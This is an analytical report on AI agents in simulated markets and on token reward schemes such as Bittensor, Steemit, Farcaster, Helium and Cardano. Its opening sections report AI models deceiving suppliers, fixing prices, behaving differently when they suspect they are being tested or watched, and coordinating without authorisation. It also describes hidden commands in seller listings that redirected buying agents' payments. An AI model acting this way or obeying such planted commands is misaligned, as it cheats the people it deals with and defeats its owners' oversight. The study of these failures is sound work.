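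By September, the newest models' behavior had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four Arena games, but all three models deceived their suppliers, which a test for collusion alone would have missed. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

An agent that fixes prices may raise its owner's profits, but it exposes the owner to prosecution in many countries. It is hard to call such an agent well-behaved, so these cartels are partly failures of individual alignment. The petrol stations are harder to explain this way because their owners had made no agreement that anyone could prosecute.

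Hendrycks's argument about selection also depends on misconduct being profitable, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fable 5 finished behind both of its competitors in the Arena, including the one that never colluded. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs gives that figure for the version in which an agent plays alone, so it can't show that breaking deals with competitors was profitable. In support of the argument, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites a simulation called La Serenissima in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234 per cent faster than honest ones. The paper argues for its own system for controlling agents, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution.

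### Buyers who take the first offer

The customers in The Crash always find the cheapest of the shops they see, but real buying agents may be less careful. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market. The customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay.

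If an order includes everything the customer asked for, the customer gains twice the usual price minus what the agent paid. When an agent pays $18 for a meal that usually costs $20, the customer gains $22, or loses the $18 if the agent forgot to check for parking the customer needs.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to find businesses on their own, although the stronger ones still beat a shopper who simply bought from the cheapest place with the right menu. This supports the case for agent markets, because the agents used conversation to learn things the menus didn't list.

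Agents made worse choices when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. More comparison did harm in both simulations, leaving shops with too few customers in The Crash and confusing the buyers in this one.

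The agents also strongly favoured whoever replied first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first typically gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer doesn't harm the customer if the offers are identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search rankings, but it does when a worse business replies faster.

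This gives sellers a reason to compete on speed even in markets that otherwise wouldn't reward it, such as hotel bookings. Hotels would then spend money on faster replies instead of better rooms.

Hadfield and Koh explain that if a market has many buyers and their agents make independent errors that average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. A bias towards the first offer doesn't average out, because every model that Bansal and colleagues tested has it. Prices and sales would then partly reflect how quickly sellers reply, whereas the Hayekian case for markets depends on prices carrying more useful information.

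Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by adding fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and the hidden commands often made them send all their payments to the cheating business. A buyer's protection therefore depended heavily on which model the agent used. This fits the earlier concern that people with better agents will get better deals.

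None of the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* learned from earlier purchases. A customer who got a bad meal might tell the agent to compare three offers next time, which could reduce the bias. Sellers would adapt too, and might find new ways to exploit the agents. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not have the same weaknesses.

### From simulated markets to deployed ones

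Simulations can show that a failure is possible and help explain it. Karten and colleagues could change only the number of shops each customer saw and watch bankruptcies rise, which is an experiment nobody can run on the records of x402.

Simulations are much worse at predicting how often a failure will happen. The bankruptcy rates in The Crash depend on the daily tax, the ban on new competitors and the absence of owners who might step in. A real shopkeeper who lost money for two weeks would probably change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Karten and colleagues think real markets are more complex in ways that would make the failures worse. That isn't obvious, because real shops sell different products, and a café with better coffee doesn't have to match every price cut next door.

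Agents may also behave differently when they know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, in which case the Arena's results overstate the danger. But Opus 4.8 sometimes behaved well because it suspected the simulation would punish misconduct, and it might behave worse where it expected no punishment. A large group of agents did coordinate without authorisation during an evaluation in 2026, but that evaluation didn't involve a market.

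The results also go out of date quickly. Andon Labs reported cartels in June and none in September, with different models. A deployed market will mix old and new models, and three runs with five copies of Sonnet can't show what happens when a shop run by Gemini competes with them.

Companies that run marketplaces for agents could find out more than any simulation can. They could randomly vary how many sellers each buying agent sees, or hold back every offer for a few seconds so that the fastest has no advantage, and then compare prices, complaints and business failures. They could also record when each seller starts using a pricing agent, which Assad and colleagues had to guess. If customers' prices rose only where all the nearby sellers had switched to agents, the agent economy would be showing the same pattern as the petrol stations.

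## What the Bittensor network pays for

Bittensor is an operating market for AI work that pays people in new tokens according to validators' scores. It launched in January 2021, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. In *Incentivizing Intelligence*, Hu, Dawn and Shaabana explained the idea behind it. AI systems would rank one another, and high-ranking ones would earn more. The resulting market would keep producing machine intelligence, much as financial markets produce prices.

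Bittensor can therefore serve as a test of whether token rewards produce quality. It provides less evidence about how autonomous agents behave, because people decide which models to run and where to put their tokens.

### Subnets and the people in them

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a contest in one kind of work, such as generating text or storing data. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports 128 subnets as of March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Delegators add their TAO, the network's main token, to the stake of a validator they trust and share the validator's earnings after it takes a commission.

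Of every 100 tokens a subnet pays out, 41 go to miners, 41 to validators and their delegators, and 18 to the subnet's owner. The owner decides what the miners must do and how validators should judge the work. According to Bittensor's *Incentive Mechanism*, miners will exploit any shortcut that fools the validators, and the owner is responsible for making good work the easiest way to earn.

### From scores to payment

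Nobody can prove that one summary is better than another the way a storage network can prove cryptographically that a file is still there. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes a procedure of the same name that instead bases payments on validators' opinions. The procedure gives more weight to validators with more stake and ignores praise backed by too little stake.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the stake in a subnet with two miners, X and Y.

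1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 between the miners. A gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8. B and C do the reverse.
2. The procedure finds a ceiling for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support. Only B and C, with 40 per cent, support 0.8 for X, so X's ceiling is 0.2. A's 60 per cent is enough to support 0.8 for Y.
3. It clips every score above the ceiling. B's and C's scores for X fall from 0.8 to 0.2.
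4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. X ranks 0.20. Y ranks 0.56, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2.
5. It pays miners in proportion to their ranks. Y gets 0.56/0.76, or about 74 per cent of the miners' reward, and X gets 26 per cent.

Without clipping, X would have ranked 0.44 and received 44 per cent. Clipping lowers X's share by the same calculation whether B and C own X and inflated its score, or X really is the better miner and A is careless. It stops a fraud in the first case but moves money from the better miner to the worse one in the second.

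Validators earn their 41 tokens through bonds, which are claims on part of a miner's success. A validator builds a bond by scoring a miner highly, and the bond adjusts gradually, so a validator earns more by spotting a good miner early. A penalty can make scores above the ceiling count for less. When the penalty is at its maximum and the bonds have settled, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the total of its scores after clipping. A keeps its full total of 1, while B and C keep 0.4 each. With 60 per cent of the stake, A receives 79 per cent of the validators' reward. B has 25 per cent of the stake and receives 13 per cent of the reward, and C has 15 per cent and receives 8 per cent.

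Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, but it is milder than the slashing of deposits described earlier, because B and C lose future income but keep the tokens they locked up.

All of this assumes that validators with most of the stake are honest. Luus, Steeves and colleagues tested an early version of the procedure in *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* against a group that gives its own miners inflated scores. Honest validators kept their share of the stake if they began with at least 60 per cent of it and the honest side did at least 75 per cent of the useful work. In later simulations of the present version, the required share of work rose when validators' scores varied more, so fraud is easiest to hide in work that is a matter of taste. With 60 per cent of the stake, the honest side had to do 60 per cent of the work when validators on the same side all agreed, and 73 per cent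 when their scores varied widely.

Those later simulations had 64 validators in total, and each side's stake was spread fairly evenly among its validators. In the example, the outcome depends entirely on whether one validator is honest.

### Why copying the majority can pay

The table shows how many of the validators' 41 tokens each of B's choices in the next round would bring, if A's scores and the earlier assumptions stay the same. The commission rate comes from *Bittensor and TAO*, a blog post on the network's finances, which reports that validators typically pass on about 82 per cent of their rewards to delegators.

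| What B does | B's tokens | Does B pay to evaluate miners? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the miners and disagrees with A | 5.4 | Yes |
| Evaluates the miners and agrees with A | 11.3 | Yes |
| Copies A's scores | 11.3 | No |
| Delegates its stake to A at 18 per cent commission | 9.2 | No |

B earns the most by copying A, even if B was right about X. Copying cuts A's pay from 32.4 tokens to 27.0, and the subnet loses a check on A's judgement. Scores backed by 85 per cent of the stake would then rest on one evaluation, but the published scores would show two validators in agreement.

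In July 2024, Opentensor, a foundation then run by one of Bittensor's founders, published *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor*. The paper sets a sensible target, which is that copying only has to cost a validator more than the commission it would pay to delegate to an honest one. In the example, B would have to lose more than 2 tokens by copying.

One remedy is commit-reveal, in which validators submit their scores in a form nobody can read and reveal them some rounds later, so a copier has only old scores to work from. This hinders copying only if the miners' quality changes in the meantime. If the same miner stays best for months, a copier can use last week's scores as well as today's. CVJ.CH reports that Bittensor has used commit-reveal since July 2024, but it overstates the effect when it says the method prevents copying.

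Opentensor proposed adding a second remedy, "liquid alpha", which varies how fast bonds adjust from one miner to the next so that late scores earn less. In a simulation with three validators and four miners, the copier was five rounds behind. When one miner's quality jumped by 0.5, on a scale where the miners' quality adds up to 1, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of rewards from 0.0071 to 0.0053. That is a cut of about a quarter, though the paper gives it as 33 per cent. When the jump was only 0.1, the cut was 6 per cent, and from the eighth round onwards liquid alpha helped the copier.

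Opentensor also used three days of real records from May 2024 to work out how long scores would have to stay hidden before copying was no longer profitable. For eight subnets, it took 5 to 15 rounds without liquid alpha and 3 to 11 with it. Opentensor left out subnets where neither remedy was enough and didn't report how many there were. Bittensor has since developed a third version of Yuma Consensus, which treats validators more fairly and handles bonds better, according to its *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*.

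### Two years of payments

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied what the rewards had paid for. They collected 6.66 million daily records of stake, reward and scores, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may gain if Bittensor looks bad. However, their data come from a public ledger, so others can repeat the calculations.

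They found that the richest 1 per cent of wallets held a median of 90 per cent of a subnet's stake and received a median of 24 per cent of its rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Concentration was lower in subnets that were older or had more wallets.

The 90 per cent figure pools miners with validators, and miners don't need stake to earn, so a low share for most wallets is expected. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. A subnet now has room for 256 participants at a time, but some subnets in the data had more than 10,000 wallets, so Lui and Sun presumably included many that had already left. In a subnet with 10,000 wallets, the top 1 per cent is 100 wallets, more than the 64 validators that CVJ.CH gives as the limit, so the subnet could look extremely concentrated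 even if its current validators held equal stakes.

The finding about majority control holds up better. When Lui and Sun repeated the calculation to test a remedy, 1 to 2 per cent of wallets were enough to hold a majority of the stake in the typical subnet, which would be three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256. Some of that stake may belong to delegators, who could move it elsewhere, but until they do, a few validators decide what counts as good work.

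Lui and Sun then measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

| Correlation of reward with | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Performance | 0.1 to 0.3 | about 0.5 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. For validators, a link between pay and stake is expected because the formula multiplies pay by stake. The result for miners would be more damaging, since the network is supposed to pay them for their work.

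### What the correlations can't show

Yuma Consensus does not pay miners for their own stake. The formulas in Lui and Sun's appendix include no stake except that of the validators who score the miner. Yet Lui and Sun write that a miner's stake "drives" its earnings.

Higher rewards more likely lead to higher stake than the other way around. Suppose three miners earn 10, 20 and 30 tokens a day because of the quality of their work, and all of them leave their earnings staked. After 30 days they have 300, 600 and 900 tokens. Stake and reward have a correlation of exactly 1, although their stake did not affect their rewards. Maymin notes that miners and validators often restake their rewards.

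A less innocent explanation is that rich operators run both validators and miners, and score their own miners generously. At least 22,900 wallets in the data had been a miner in one subnet and a validator in another. This is only weak evidence of self-scoring, because no wallet can be both in the same subnet and an operator can use separate wallets. The order of events would help distinguish the explanations. Lui and Sun would have a much stronger case if miners' rewards rose after they bought stake than if their stake grew only after their rewards did.

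The measure of performance is a bigger problem. For miners, Lui and Sun used what Bittensor calls trust, which is a miner's rank after clipping divided by its rank without clipping. In the example, Y has a trust of 1 and X has a trust of 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. Trust measures how much validators with most of the stake object to other validators' praise of a miner, rather than how good the miner is.

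A subnet that pays miners exactly according to quality could therefore fail Lui and Sun's test. Suppose every validator agrees that three miners deserve scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No score exceeds the ceiling, so all three miners have a trust of 1. The best miner earns seven times as much as the worst, but trust can't predict that difference because it is the same for all three.

The low correlation for miners is therefore poor evidence that Bittensor underpays good work. It also isn't evidence that the network pays for quality, because the study has no measure of quality independent of the validators' opinions. A better study would send the same tasks to many miners, have graders judge the answers without knowing who produced them, and compare the grades with pay. According to CVJ.CH, one subnet produces trading signals, which researchers could judge without graders by checking which ones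 made money.

### Paying for agreement

Lui and Sun proposed three ways to connect miners' pay more closely to performance, and recalculated past rewards under each. The first adjusts each participant's reward according to its trust. The second mixes trust into the miners' ranking. The third leaves the ranking alone and adds a bonus of up to 20 per cent for trust. The table gives the largest changes they found.

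| Proposal | Change in correlation of miners' pay with trust | Change in correlation of miners' pay with stake |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust rewards by trust | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Mix trust into the ranking | +0.36 | −0.91 |
| Add a bonus for trust | +0.009 | −0.0035 |

The first and third would hardly change anything. The second is powerful, though Lui and Sun's numbers for it don't quite fit together, because a correlation that starts between 0.5 and 0.8 can't fall by 0.91 and end near 0.05.

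Making pay depend on trust is bound to raise the correlation between the two. Taken to its extreme, the second proposal would base miners' pay on trust alone, so the three miners with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would all earn the same. The network would then reward agreement about miners' work rather than its quality.

Lui and Sun's proposal for spreading power is more promising. They would cap the stake that counts for any wallet at the 88th percentile, so stake above that level would add no influence. The share of wallets needed for a majority would rise from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. They treat a 22 per cent penalty on large holders as the drawback. Like Chaffer's limits on voting stakes, the cap would encourage large holders to split their tokens among several wallets. A subnet's limited number of places would make this harder, but recalculating old records can't show how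 many holders would try.

### Letting investors choose the subnets

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025. The next day, Bittensor introduced dynamic TAO, an upgrade that changed how the network divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had voted on the division. *State of Bittensor*, by the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, explains that a much smaller group controlled the decision because votes depended on stake, and that a fixed set of validators couldn't keep up with a growing number of subnets.

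Each subnet now has its own token, which anyone can buy with TAO from an automated pool. In an example from *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026), a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 40,000 subnet tokens, so the price is 0.025 TAO. The pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If an investor adds 100 TAO, the investor receives about 3,636 subnet tokens, leaving 40,000,000/1,100, or about 36,364, in the pool. The price rises by 21 per cent to about 0.030 TAO. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise the price by only 2 per cent.

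At first, subnets received new TAO in proportion to the price of their tokens. The idea was that investors would study the subnets and buy the tokens of good ones. kollab3's *Bittensor Ecosystem Deep Dive* describes how subnets could exploit this. A team arranged for people to push up its token's price, collected a larger share of the new TAO and gradually sold its holdings, without having to produce anything useful.

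In November 2025, Bittensor began allocating new tokens to subnets by net flow instead of price. Net flow is the TAO that people put into a subnet minus what they take out, with each flow's weight halving every 30 days. Faking demand now ties up real money, and withdrawing that money later counts against the subnet. But the measure still depends on what investors do. A subnet that does excellent work and has contented investors who neither buy nor sell would have a net flow of zero and, by kollab3's account, would receive no new tokens.

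Maymin found that, over 406 days after the upgrade, tokens of small subnets gained about 1 percentage point a day more than those of large ones. He attributes the difference to participants putting their rewards back into the pools. Adding an amount equal to 1 per cent of a pool's TAO raises the token's price by about 2 per cent, and a given reward is a larger percentage of a small pool. A small subnet's token can therefore rise without any improvement in the subnet's AI.

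In December 2025, the network halved its output of new TAO, which should have halved this advantage if Maymin was right. It fell from 1.17 to 0.51 points a day. This supports his explanation fairly well, although the halving wasn't the only change, since the network had switched to net flow a month earlier. He also warns that trading costs would wipe out the gain for anyone investing $100,000. Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor, but his findings are hardly favorable to it. He notes that under both rules, subnets that attract money receive more new tokens, which can attract more money.

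His study shows that token prices, which set the rewards for nine months, moved for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's work. It doesn't measure that quality, so it can't show whether dynamic TAO directs rewards to better subnets.

### Customers' money and new tokens

Paying customers are better judges of a service than investors, because they want the service itself. The network currently creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 TAO a day, which Maymin valued at about $1.2 million in March 2026. Estimates of what customers pay vary much more widely.

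BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) puts revenue at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026 and describes it as fees from users of subnets' services, excluding new tokens. *Bittensor and TAO* puts outside revenue at $3 million to $15 million for a whole year, compared with about $323 million in new tokens. The network created roughly $2.60 in tokens for every dollar from customers on the first estimate, using Maymin's March price, and between $22 and $108 on the second.

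The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with other figures. DefiLlama's *TAO* attributes the $43 million to a firm called Canonical Labs and marks its figures as unverified. It also reports that subnets running AI models for customers receive $22 to $40 in new tokens per dollar of revenue. New tokens for the quarter were worth about $112 million at Maymin's price. Even if those subnets had received all of them, their revenue would have been at most about $5 million. The other $38 million would have had to come from other services, such as training and data. Without a list of customers, nobody can rule out that some of the money came from subnets' own teams, just as most of the x402 payments came from sellers' own wallets.

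Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers, is the best-known example of real use. By February 2026 it had 400,000 users and had processed 9.1 trillion tokens (here, pieces of text), according to MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*. MPost also calls it the top open-source provider on OpenRouter, a service where developers can easily switch between providers, so developers must find it worth the price.

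Pine Analytics, a research firm cited by AMBCrypto, estimates that Chutes receives new tokens worth $52 million a year, or about $130 per user. Pine expects that when the network next halves its issue of new tokens, either prices will roughly double, miners will leave, or the gap between subsidy and revenue will grow. At DefiLlama's ratios, doubling prices would not be nearly enough. Unless TAO rose in value, a subnet that now receives $22 in tokens for each $1 from customers would lose $11 to the halving and need $12 from customers to keep the same income.

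Many young companies sell below cost to attract customers, so subsidies don't prove failure. TAO holders bear the cost of these subsidies through dilution, and they may get something in return. CVJ.CH reports that participants trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on the network, which took a good deal of coordination among strangers. The article doesn't compare the model with others or give its cost in tokens.

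### What insiders concede

In the MPost interview, Mark Basa, who founded a site that tracks Bittensor's subnets, said some had "received millions in emissions and built very little". He was more impressed by subnets that had won customers while receiving modest rewards.

Yuma, an investment company that shares its name with the consensus procedure, is more hopeful. In a report quoted in Crypto.jobs' *Yuma Reports Growing Subnet Ecosystem in First Bittensor Industry Analysis* (2026), it describes "the first signs" of value flowing back into subnet tokens. But in another report, summarised in TAO Daily's *Yuma’s Subnet Valuation Report Is Out*, Yuma acknowledges that customers don't strictly need a subnet's token to use its AI. A subnet could therefore gain customers without anyone buying its token, and since new TAO now depends on investors' purchases, its miners might earn nothing extra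 for pleasing those customers.

Bittensor's developers did respond when participants exploited the rules, first with remedies for copying and then with the change from price to net flow. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, whose names are not public, hold the keys to the blockchain, and any two of them can change its software without a vote. The market didn't produce the repairs by itself, which gives some support to Miller and Drexler's view that markets need islands of central direction. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, has published a plan to decentralise it fully by about December 2027. After that, a change like the one in November 2025 would presumably need the consent of token holders who profit from the existing rules.

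## What other token reward schemes bought

It's hard to tell what Bittensor's tokens bought, but some other schemes are easier to judge. Researchers have counted the votes people sold on a blogging site, compared paid and unpaid users of a social network, tested the radio coverage a token paid for, and traced who controls the computers behind a blockchain. People and their bots collected these rewards, so the studies are evidence about token incentives more than about AI agents.

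### Votes for sale on Steemit

Steemit is a blogging site that pays people to write good posts and to find them. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) examined 539 million actions by Steemit's 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. By the end of that period, the site's blockchain was creating about 53,800 new tokens a day to reward posts, worth roughly $135,000 at the study's exchange rate. A post's share depended on the votes it received in its first week, and each vote counted in proportion to the tokens the voter had locked up. The post's author took 75 per cent of its reward, and its voters shared the rest.

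The voters' share favoured people who voted early for posts that later became popular. Each voter's part depended on how much their vote raised the square root of the post's total voting weight. If a post finished with 100 units, whoever cast the first 25 earned √25/√100, or half of the voters' share, while whoever cast the last 25 earned (√100 − √75)/√100, or about 13 per cent. To stop people from voting instantly, the rules cut the reward for any vote in a post's first half hour and gave the difference to the author.

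Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared, before anyone could have read it, and again at 1,803 seconds, just after the half-hour penalty ended. The penalty changed when people voted, but it gave them no reason to read the post first. Some of the six-second votes may have come from authors voting for their own posts, who lost nothing because the penalty went back to them. *A Puff of Steem* (2018), a mathematical study of the site's rules, found that self-voting was profitable and could make the site worse at picking out good posts.

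Selling votes could also pay better than casting them honestly. When a vote moves $1 of the daily reward to a post, the author gets 75 cents and the voters split 25 cents. An honest voter gets only a share of the 25 cents, while a voter who sells can also charge the author up to 75 cents.

Li and Palanisamy found these sales by looking for payments whose message contained only a link to the payer's recent post, then checking whether the recipient voted for that post. Recipients did so 2.9 million times, after 16 per cent of all transfers. One recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 per vote. Large token holders rented their voting power to the bots that sold votes, and one of them earned more than $1.5 million.

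The 16 per cent is a share of transfers, not of votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so these sales accounted for a small minority of votes. Their share of total voting power was probably larger, because the bots had borrowed voting power from rich holders. The method also misses sales settled in another currency.

Steemit's main defence is the downvote, which reduces a post's reward. According to *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), downvotes stop bots that spam frequently from making money, but other bots still collect rewards and discourage people from writing. Steemit pays people for upvotes but not downvotes, so this defence relies on volunteers.

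The site attracted a lot of writing, and many authors earned more than $10 while holding hardly any tokens. But sign-ups rose and fell with the token's price, which suggests many users came for the money. Li and Palanisamy didn't measure the quality of the posts, and their data end before 2020, when many users left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain.

### Competing rewards on Farcaster

Farcaster, a social network similar to X, opened to the public in 2023. It has no token of its own and lets anyone reward its users with any token, so several schemes have run on the same site. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers 574,829 users who had linked a wallet to their account, about 64 per cent of all users, with data up to April 2025.

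The study compared three reward programmes. In the DEGEN programme, users nominated each other's posts by replying with an amount of the token. MOXIE used a public formula that counted posts, replies and staked tokens. Farcaster's own programme pays users between $1 and $300 a week in USDC, based on a secret formula that measures how much engagement they attract.

| Programme | Total paid | Median per recipient | Gini coefficient | Weekly recipients who were new to the programme |
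|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN | $49.6 million | $111 | 0.84 | 59% at its peak, 16% near the end |
| MOXIE | $1.7 million | $1.95 | 0.92 | 7.6% on average |
| Farcaster's own | $518,000 | $1.00 | 0.86 | 48% on average |

Yang and colleagues give the range in the last column as 7.6 to 70 per cent, although the highest weekly figure they describe is 59 per cent. They conclude that DEGEN's nominations were more open to newcomers than MOXIE's formula. However, every recipient is new in a programme's first week, and the share of new recipients tends to fall as the programme ages, so comparing one programme's peak with another's average exaggerates the difference. DEGEN still paid more people in total, but its 47,748 recipients were only about twice MOXIE's 21,505. Farcaster's own programme paid 28,181.

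The Gini coefficients, including those for tips between users, ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. The highest was for tips in a token called HIGHER, but two bots sent 92 per cent of those tips, mostly in amounts worth less than a few cents. The lowest was for tips in MOXIE, which automatically passes part of some users' rewards on to their followers.

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the study, describes the inequality in Farcaster rewards as lower than Steemit's, for which it gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.99. But the Farcaster figures leave out everyone who received nothing. If a programme pays a fraction f of users and the Gini coefficient among them is G, the coefficient for all users is 1 − f(1 − G). Farcaster's own programme paid 3.15 per cent of users, so counting everyone raises its coefficient from 0.86 to more than 0.99. Neither figure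 shows whether the money went to the right people, since a site with a few excellent writers might have good reason to pay them most of it.

### More posts, but not clearly better ones

Yang and colleagues matched each reward recipient with a similar user who hadn't been paid, and compared the two over the four weeks before and after the first payment. DEGEN's programme led people to post more. Farcaster's own programme had no clear effect on posting, but its recipients received more likes. None of the three programmes increased re-posts of recipients' work, and all appeared to reduce them. Yang and colleagues treat likes and re-posts as signs of quality, and conclude that the rewards mostly increased the quantity of posts rather than their quality.

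That conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment. The researchers first found that rewards increased most kinds of activity, then held a user's other activity constant, including activity after the payment. Suppose a reward leads someone to write four posts a week instead of two, and the average post gets eight re-posts instead of ten. Total re-posts rise from 20 to 32, but a comparison that holds the number of posts constant shows a fall. The adjusted result therefore describes each post more than a person's total contribution.

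Yang and colleagues also report that more payments from Farcaster's own programme went with fewer re-posts. They describe this as about 30 fewer re-posts for each additional payment, but their calculation uses the logarithm of the number of payments, so the figure applies to a proportional increase in payments. Likes are also a doubtful sign of quality here because the programme pays for engagement.

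Farcaster's co-founder and the developers of DEGEN and MOXIE have all reported users farming rewards, which is further evidence that people wrote for the formulas. MOXIE's public formula made farming easier, a good argument for keeping a formula secret. But secrecy also makes a programme more opaque, because users cannot check whether it paid them fairly.

Airdrops, free tokens that a project hands out to attract attention, had mixed results. Sign-ups jumped when the DEGEN project announced one. But users' wallets held 440,274 different tokens, many of them unsolicited, and users had never sent 258,138 of the 440,274 to anyone. In one week in March 2025, 9,023 people sent their first tip, while only 270 received their first. Yang and colleagues suspect that the senders were responding to promotions that asked them to send USDC to qualify for an airdrop or unlock features of a new wallet.

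Farcaster's daily users peaked at 73,180 in July 2024, shortly before DEGEN's programme ended, and then settled at about 42,000. This suggests that some users left because the rewards ended, though measuring from a single day's peak exaggerates the loss. The drop also doesn't clearly show what happens when rewards stop, because MOXIE's programme began in August.

### Helium's hotspots

Helium pays people to host small radio stations, called hotspots, that carry data for devices such as sensors and pet trackers. The network started with 150 hotspots in August 2019 and had 100,000 by July 2021, according to *Helium Network Reaches Major Milestone* (Mong, 2021), a post on the company's blog. *Measuring a decentralized network* (APNIC, 2022), an article by a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, whose group had studied the network, reports that it had 400,000 by February 2022.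 Hotspots cost about $400 each, so owners had spent roughly $160 million on them. Most owners had only one or two.

Helium's result was impressive for a token. The project got strangers to pay for a large radio network before it had many customers, and the network did not end up with just a few big owners.

But Helium wanted hotspots that provided useful coverage. It pays tokens for carrying customers' data and for proving coverage, which hotspots do by detecting each other's signals. *Techno-Economic Assessment in Communications* (2023) describes each hotspot's location as cryptographically verified, but this overstates what the checks prove. A digital signature shows which hotspot sent a message, and a received signal shows that two hotspots are within range of each other, but neither shows where the hotspots are.

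Helium counts hotspots as valid witnesses for one another only if they are at least 300 metres apart. An owner with five hotspots in one house could register them at five addresses far enough apart to meet this rule. APNIC doesn't estimate how many owners did this. Each false location would still need a $400 hotspot, so it would cost far more than a false account on a website.

The San Diego group's tests raised doubts about real hotspots too. The group put a device in the same room as a hotspot for several days, and the network received only 73 per cent of its messages. When the researchers walked through a city sending messages, a simple model that gave every hotspot a 300-metre range did not match where messages got through. More than half of the hotspots also needed another hotspot to relay incoming data, usually because they were behind a firewall. The tests show that a map of hotspots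 is a poor guide to coverage, though one device in one room can't establish how reliable the whole network is.

Helium did attract customers, but demand lagged far behind supply. *Helium built a network and now it has customers* (Higginbotham, 2021) reported agreements that let users of two established network companies, Senet and Actility, connect through Helium. An undated blog post by Ubidots, which sells software for connected devices, reported nearly 878,000 hotspots, about 40 per cent of which had not yet carried any device data. These measurements are several years old, and Helium has since extended its network to mobile coverage, so we can't tell from them whether customers now use the equipment.

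### Cardano's many pools and few operators

Cardano is a blockchain whose designers wanted about 500 independent operators to maintain its ledger. Holders of its coin, ADA, can run a computer that adds blocks of transactions to the ledger, or delegate their coins to someone who does. An operator and its delegators form a pool and share the rewards.

The design paper, *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018), proved that paying pools in proportion to their size would leave at most one pool. Suppose two pools each earn 100 ADA and cost 10 ADA to run. Separately, they have 180 ADA to share among their members, but if they merge and pay the running cost only once, they have 190. Cardano therefore stops increasing a pool's rewards once the pool holds 1/500 of all ADA, or about 77 million coins.

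An operator whose pool reaches that cap can open another. To discourage this, Cardano pays a bonus to pools in which the operator invests, or "pledges", its own coins. An operator who opens ten pools has to divide its pledge among them, so each pool qualifies for a smaller bonus. Cardano has used this scheme since July 2020, according to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024).

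*Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano's Rewards Scheme*, a 2022 paper from the University of Edinburgh's Blockchain Technology Lab, simulated the scheme. In one version, 1,000 simulated holders looked for the most profitable use of their coins, and the rules were designed to produce ten pools. At Cardano's pledge setting of 0.3, ten separate operators each ended up with one pool, but at 0.003, one operator took half of the pools.

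The real network looks more like the second result. Henin (2026), in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, traced 76.7 per cent of the coins in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly to 83 organisations, most of which run several pools. Cardano's *CIP 50*, a proposal to change the rules, reports that about 25 organisations control more than half of block production, whereas it would take 251 if there were 500 equal and independent pools. The network is also moving away from independent pools. Input Output, which develops Cardano, reports that the number of organisations running several pools has grown from 23 to 85, while the number of pools run by single-pool operators has fallen from 555 to 291.

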